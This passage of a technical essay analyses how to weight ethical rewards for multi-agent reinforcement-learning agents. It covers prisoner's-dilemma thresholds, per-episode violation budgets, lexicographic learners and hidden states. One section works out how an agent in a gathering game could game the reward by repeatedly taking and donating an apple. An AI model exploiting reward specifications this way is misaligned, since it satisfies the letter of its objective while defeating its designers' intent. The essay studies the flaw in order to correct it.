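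At 0°, only a player's own payoff counts, and at 45° both players' payoffs count equally. Raising the weight on social welfare moves the angle towards 45° without reaching it. In game B, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from about 18°, but mutual defection remains one up to 45°. Beyond 45°, a player cares more about the other's payoff than its own, so cooperating with a defector is worthwhile because it transfers 2 from the cooperator to the defector. A designer can produce this preference by using only the other player's payoff as the ethical reward, with a weight above 1.

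Designers can also make agents averse to inequality. Economists distinguish between disliking being ahead and disliking being behind. The first discourages a player from exploiting a cooperator and, if strong enough, makes mutual cooperation stable in games A and B. The second discourages a player from cooperating with a defector, so mutual defection remains stable, as it did with the equality reward described earlier.

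An ethical reward could also depend on the worst-off agent, following the philosopher John Rawls. Apt and Schäfer leave this objective to future work. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, tested a version in which four agents gather berries and can throw them to one another. An agent receives 0.4 if it improves the situation of the worst-off agent and loses 0.4 if it could have but did not. Woodgate and colleagues report higher welfare, more fairness and a better outcome for the worst-off agent than with agents that received only the game's own rewards, which already encouraged cooperation. They compared only one strength of ethical reward with none, so their results cannot locate a threshold. For games A and B, the thresholds can be calculated from the payoffs.

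| Ethical reward | Game A: both cooperate from | Game A: both defect up to | Game B: both cooperate from | Game B: both defect up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | every weight |
| Other player's payoff | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Lower of the two payoffs | 0.67 | every weight | 0.33 | every weight |
| Minus the gap between the payoffs | 0.4 | every weight | 0.25 | every weight |

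Whether a high weight removes mutual defection depends on what happens when one player starts to cooperate alone. In both games, this raises the other player's payoff, lowers the minimum payoff to 0 and creates a gap between the two payoffs. It raises their sum only in game A.

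## What the weight cannot correct

Choosing a threshold weight assumes that the ethical reward is correct. If it is wrong, a larger weight makes agents pursue the mistake more single-mindedly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that someone has already specified the reward correctly, though their own gathering game shows how easily a designer can miss a mistake. They warn that agents would maximise a wrong reward as if it were morally good, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design of any real environment.

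### A bonus that pays for breaking a rule

In the gathering game, taking an apple from the box has an ethical reward of −1 for an agent with 10 or more, and donating one has an ethical reward of 0.7 for an agent with more than 10. An agent with exactly 10 apples can therefore take one, put it back at the next step and start again. With a bonus of b and γ = 0.8, the ethical value of one such cycle is

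−1 + 0.8b

At the published bonus of 0.7, this is −0.44, so the cycle loses ethical value. But at 2.34, the alternative bonus that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say would lead to the same equilibria, the cycle gains 0.87. The sign changes at a bonus of 1.25.

Raising the ethical weight makes this worse. In the published payoff table, an agent gains no individual reward by taking an apple from the box and loses 1 by donating one. The total value of a cycle is therefore w·(0.8b − 1) − 0.8.

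| Ethical weight | Total value of a cycle, bonus 0.7 | Total value of a cycle, bonus 2.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.02 | −0.36 |
| 1 | −1.24 | 0.07 |
| 2.6 | −1.94 | 1.47 |
| 10 | −5.20 | 7.92 |

With the larger bonus, an agent that has no more rewarding option will start cycling once the weight exceeds 0.92. A designer who responds to the rule-breaking by raising the weight gives the agent a stronger incentive to continue.

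Recomputing the weight does not help either. Suppose the box is full and the other agent never takes from it. An agent that follows the rule can't earn more bonuses, so its ethical value is 0. An agent that cycles forever has an ethical value of 0.872/(1 − 0.64) = 2.42. The published process targets the policy with the highest total ethical value, so here it would target cycling and then compute a weight high enough to make cycling worthwhile.

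The claim about 2.34 rests on Theorem 3 of the same paper, which allows a designer to rescale penalties and bonuses separately. The theorem is correct but applies only to games with a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, in which each agent's policy maximises both parts at once. When the box is full, an agent maximises the penalties part by never taking an apple, and the bonuses part by taking apples to make room for its own donations. No policy does both, even at a bonus of 0.7, so the game has no ethical policy in the strict sense here, and the relative size of bonus and penalty determines what the agents learn. At 0.7 the sum happens to favour the rule, which is consistent with the good behaviour in the published simulations.

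The formal requirements on the ethical reward allow the cycle. One requirement is that no action may earn both a penalty and a bonus, but in the cycle the agent gets the penalty for one action and the bonus for the next. The two limits on apples do prevent the agent from completing the cycle without a penalty. An agent with nine apples may take one from the box without penalty, but it earns no bonus for donating until it has 11, and going from 10 to 11 by taking an apple from the box breaks the rule.

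A designer can prevent this cycle by making the penalty at least as large as the bonus, because the bonus comes a step later. Comparing the selected policy with the separate maxima of penalties and bonuses, as suggested earlier, would reveal other conflicts of this kind.

### What is at stake for each agent

Because the threshold is proportional to the agents' individual rewards, the designer has to know those rewards too, which is a serious requirement when third parties bring agents with their own priorities. If an owner values every apple ten times as highly as the designer assumed, a weight of 2.6 has the effect of 0.26.

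One misjudged agent can also change what the others do. Suppose one player in game B, the second prisoner's dilemma, has individual payoffs ten times as large as the other's. That player will cooperate with a cooperator only if w is at least 10, and with a defector only if w is at least 20. At w = 1.5, two ordinary players could sustain mutual cooperation, but the high-stakes player defects. The ordinary player then defects too, because it needs a weight of at least 2 to cooperate with a defector. At weights between 2 and 10, the ordinary player cooperates and the high-stakes player exploits it.

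A common weight must exceed 20 to make cooperation dominant for both players, which is ten times the threshold for the ordinary player. The designer could avoid the excess by setting separate weights just above 2 and 20.

Apart from fairness, separate weights have a practical problem: if they depend on the stakes that owners report, owners have a reason to misreport them. An owner would overstate its stakes to get larger bonuses for its agent, or understate them if it expected the agent to be penalized. For example, if an agent gains 20 by breaking a rule and its owner reports a gain of 2, the designer might set the penalty at 2.2, and the agent would still come out 17.8 ahead. A common weight based on an upper limit for everyone's stakes removes this incentive, but only if the designer can find such a limit without asking the owners.

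### Compromises that no weight selects

Some policies are never optimal at any weight, even if the designer knows every reward exactly. Suppose an agent has three policies.

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ethical | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

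The compromise beats the selfish policy only if 4 + 4w > 10 (w > 1.5), and the ethical policy only if 4 + 4w > 10w (w < 0.67). No weight meets both conditions, so the agent switches directly from no ethical value to the maximum as the weight passes 1. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, illustrates the same limit with a self-driving car that trades speed against comfort, where one policy is Pareto optimal but no weighted sum selects it.

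This limit is harmless under full ethical priority, and here the ethical policy is optimal at every weight above 1. The limit matters to a designer who would accept some ethical loss to spare the agent a large individual loss. That designer could instead require an ethical value of at least 4 and let the agent maximise its individual value among the policies that meet this requirement. Of the three policies, the agent would then choose the compromise.

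If only averages matter, an agent can do better than the compromise, which scores 4 on both rewards, by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the selfish and the ethical policy. It then averages 5 on both. But in any single episode, it is either entirely selfish or entirely ethical.

### Good on average, bad in some episodes

A coin toss is an acceptable compromise only if good episodes can make up for bad ones. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery truck with two large clients. If the truck serves only one client per episode, chosen at random, it treats them equally on average. But a client that receives nothing in an episode may end its contract.

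A weighted sum of expected values does not depend on how violations are spread over episodes. Suppose one gatherer steals an apple every day and another steals ten apples every tenth day. If they are otherwise alike and there is no discounting, they have the same total value at every weight. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) trains agents to avoid the second pattern in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and develops tools. It defines three kinds of violation: killing harmless creatures, harvesting more than eight units of wood in an episode, and killing hostile creatures that are still far away.

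They compared four methods. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation and in some versions ends the episode after one or more violations. The second is a weighted sum, tried at five weights. The third limits the average number of violations by raising the weight automatically when the average is above a target and lowering it when it is below, a technique known as a Lagrangian constraint. The fourth gives the agent a budget of k violations in each episode. For an episode with game return R and v violations, the agent's utility is

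σ(12·(k + 0.5 − v))·R − ρ·v

where σ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1, and ρ is a small charge per violation. With k = 1, ρ = 1 and a return of 34, an episode is worth 34 without violations and about 33 with one. With two violations it is worth about −2, because the switch removes nearly all credit for the return. At each step, the agent receives the change in this utility as its reward. It also sees its totals so far, so it knows whether it has used up its budget.

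Singh and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, with three training runs per setting, and counted violations in about 2,400 episodes. An agent trained without an ethical term averaged a return of 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. The table compares three of the agents trained under some restriction on killing.

| | Average return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
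|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average (0.5 per episode) | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum (w = 0.1) | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget works as intended, but the comparison with the weighted sum overstates its advantage. The weighted-sum agent killed almost twice as often on average, which accounts for part of its worse result however the killings were spread. Its weight was also too low to deter killing. Singh and colleagues estimate that a killing adds about 2.5 to the return, and each one has an ethical reward of −10, so the threshold for deterring killing should be a weight of around 0.25. At a higher weight, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.18 killings, with a return of 32.9. In this game, the weighted sum can therefore give nearly the same protection with a loss of about 1.3 points of return.

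The spread of violations made more difference in the harvesting task. At similar returns, the agent with a budget of one violation committed more than one in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on its average number of violations. This result is less certain because one of the training runs failed. The study also uses only one game, with a single agent.

With full ethical priority, the four methods performed much alike, each bringing killings close to zero while losing 5 to 6 points of return. This is because an episode can't contain a negative number of violations, so if the average is zero, practically every episode has none. A per-episode budget is therefore most useful when some violations are unavoidable or tolerable and the designer does not want them to accumulate in a few episodes.

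With several agents, the running totals would become part of the state, so the game would still be Markov but much larger.

### Several values at once

Designers often want agents to respect more than one value, in order of priority. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues proved in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* that a weighted sum can achieve this for a single agent in a finite environment. For any ranking of the values, there are positive weights at which every policy that is optimal for the weighted sum is also best according to the ranking. For two values, the proof computes the largest ratio of gain to loss. For three or more, it combines all values except the highest into one weighted reward, then repeats the two-value argument with that reward and the highest value.

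This would also repair the gathering game. If the designer treats the norm against taking and the praise for donating as two values and ranks the norm higher, an agent will never break the norm to earn a bonus. With a bonus of 2.34, the weight on penalties must be more than 0.8 × 2.34 = 1.87 times the weight on bonuses for the cycle to lose ethical value.

However, the weights do not have to follow the order of priority, which can be dangerous. In one experiment, a self-driving car should put safety first, comfort second and reaching its destination third. It loses 10 for hitting a pedestrian and 10 for driving over a bumpy area. The method returned weights of 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for reaching the destination. In training, the car learned to avoid pedestrians and bumps, as intended, because some route avoids both. But a collision reduces its weighted total by 5.5 and a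 bump by 7.5, so if it had to choose between one collision and one bump, it would hit the pedestrian. The guarantee covers only the environment and starting positions for which the designer computed the weights.

The method was supposed to choose small weights, but nothing in this example makes it do so. It minimises the total value of the ethical policy, provided that this policy beats all others. The car's ethical policy incurs no penalties for safety or comfort, so its total is 6 whatever their weights. If some penalty for the highest value were unavoidable, the total would fall without limit as that value's weight rose, and no minimum would exist. Minimising the sum of the weights would avoid both problems.

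Computation time grows quickly with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it in an artificial grid environment that gains a dimension with each value. With seven cells per dimension, the calculation took 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and almost 5 hours for seven. Most of this increase comes from the larger number of states, but the time per state also rose about ninefold from four values to seven. Nearly all the time goes into finding the policies that are optimal for some weights. If the designer later changes the ranking, they only have to repeat the remaining steps, which take a fraction of a second.

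### Moral conflicts inside the ethical reward

Critics object to reward-based methods themselves, as well as to the choice of numbers. The 2025 thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* argues that these methods commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences alone determine whether it is right. Philosophers disagree about whether every ethical theory can be expressed in consequentialist form.

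Another objection in the thesis is that a reward settles moral conflicts implicitly. In its main example, a delivery robot sees a person drowning, but someone else stands on the narrow bridge it must cross to attempt the rescue. If the robot hurries, it may push the person on the bridge into the water. Suppose the ethical reward is 6 for the rescue and −10 for pushing someone in. If the risk of pushing the person is 50%, hurrying is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so the robot hurries. If the risk is 70%, hurrying is worth 6 − 7 = −1, so it waits. The ethical weight multiplies both rewards, so it cannot change which outweighs the other. The designer resolved the conflict when choosing 6 and −10, perhaps without thinking of this case.

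The objection that the weighted reward is consequentialist is only partly right, because a designer can attach a penalty to an act itself. In the gathering game, an agent with enough apples receives the penalty for trying to take another even if it gets nothing. But the agent still adds up its discounted penalties over time. If breaking a rule once now would prevent it from breaking the same rule at each of the next three steps, it compares −1 with −(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51) = −1.95 and breaks the rule. Many people who believe in strict moral rules would refuse that trade, but no choice of weight makes the agent refuse it.

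The thesis proposes agents that reason from facts to obligations. For example, a person in the water is a reason to rescue, a person on the bridge is a reason not to push, and a priority between the two decides conflicts. Each moral decision is explicit, and a human or automated judge can correct the agent when it overlooks a reason or applies the wrong priority. But a fixed priority gives the same answer whether the risk of pushing someone in is 1% or 99%. The thesis discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as a weakness of its framework.

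### Constraints and lexicographic learners

Instead of an ethical weight, a designer can also use a hard constraint, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. This is the best way to enforce a clear prohibition, because it works however much the agent would gain by breaking the rule. If an agent with enough apples cannot take one from the box, the take-and-donate cycle disappears, and the designer doesn't need to know what the agent stands to gain or lose.

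However, constraints require the designer to control which actions are available and to recognise the forbidden ones in advance. Recognising them is difficult when an action is wrong only because of what happens several steps later. Two prohibitions can also conflict and leave the agent with no permitted action. Constraints are also less suited to praiseworthy acts. A designer could force agents to donate their surplus, but donating would then be a duty, whereas under the ethical reward it is good but beyond duty.

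The other option is a lexicographic learner, which uses individual reward only to break ties in ethical value. Its main advantage is that the scale of the individual rewards does not matter, so the designer needs no threshold. If the learner also ranks penalties above bonuses, the size of the bonus does not matter either.

The disadvantages appear in learning and in games. An agent that estimates ethical values with some error will almost never find two exactly equal, so its individual reward may have hardly any influence. Researchers therefore often let the agent treat nearly equal values as equal, but the designer then has to choose how large a difference to ignore. The designer also needs control over how the agents learn, which the weighted reward was meant to make unnecessary.

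Games between lexicographic learners may also have no equilibrium, even if the agents can choose at random. Suppose a fishing boat and a lifeboat each decide whether to go out in a storm. The fishing boat gains an individual reward of 1 if it goes out, while the lifeboat loses 1 if it does. If both go out, the lifeboat receives an ethical reward of 1 for assisting, and the fishing boat receives an ethical reward of −1 for endangering the lifeboat.

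If both boats rank ethical reward strictly above self-interest (a lexicographic ordering), the game has no equilibrium. The lifeboat goes out for certain if there is any chance that the fishing boat does, and the fishing boat stays in port if there is any chance that the lifeboat goes out. But if the fishing boat stays in port, so does the lifeboat, and then the fishing boat prefers to go out. A weighted sum gives up strict priority, but for any w above 1 it produces exactly one equilibrium, in which each boat goes out with probability 1/w. At w = 10, both are at sea together 1% of the time.

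### Hidden states and imperfect learning

The theorems about finite weights assume that agents see the full state. If an agent cannot tell two situations apart, it must follow the same rule in both, and an ethical policy may no longer exist. Suppose an agent meets travellers, 10% of whom need help. It receives an ethical reward of 1 for helping someone in need and −0.2 for intruding on someone who isn't. If it can see who needs help, one policy maximises both parts of the ethical reward. If it can't, helping everyone has an average ethical value of 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 per traveller, so the agent is better off helping nobody. A higher weight makes it more reluctant to help and does not give it the information it lacks.

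The proofs also rely on each agent having a deterministic best response, which may not exist when states look alike. For example, a robot may be in one of two identical-looking corridors, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. If it always turns left, it never leaves the second corridor, but if it turns at random at every step, it eventually leaves either. A robot with memory could also try one direction first and then the other, but the designer would then have far more policies to consider.

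Approximate learning weakens the guarantee in a way that can be calculated. Suppose an agent's learned policy falls short of its best response by at most ε in total value. Let D be the ethical value it loses compared with its best-ethically-dominant policy, and w* the threshold weight. Its individual gain is at most w*·D, so its total shortfall is at least (w − w*)·D. Therefore

D ≤ ε / (w − w*)

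A small learning error can cause a larger ethical loss when the weight is closer to the threshold. In the single-agent version of the public civility game, the threshold is 0.7, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a weight of 0.71. The table shows how much total value the agent loses by ignoring the bin.

| Weight | Total value of using the bin | Total value of ignoring it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
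| 0.71 | 2.29 | 2.27 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.99 | 2.27 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.39 | 2.27 | 58% |

At a weight of 0.71, an agent that comes within about 1% of the best attainable total may still ignore the bin. Q-learning found the right policy in this small game, but a neural network in a larger one could easily make an error of that size. A designer who expects imperfect learners should therefore choose a margin that matches their likely error. But the margin can't be too large, because a very high weight magnifies errors in the agents' estimates of ethical value.

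A weight can make ethical behaviour the most rewarding option, but agents still have to discover it. The bound is therefore useful only if the agents come reasonably close to a best response, and the group-trained agents in Externality Mushrooms did not.
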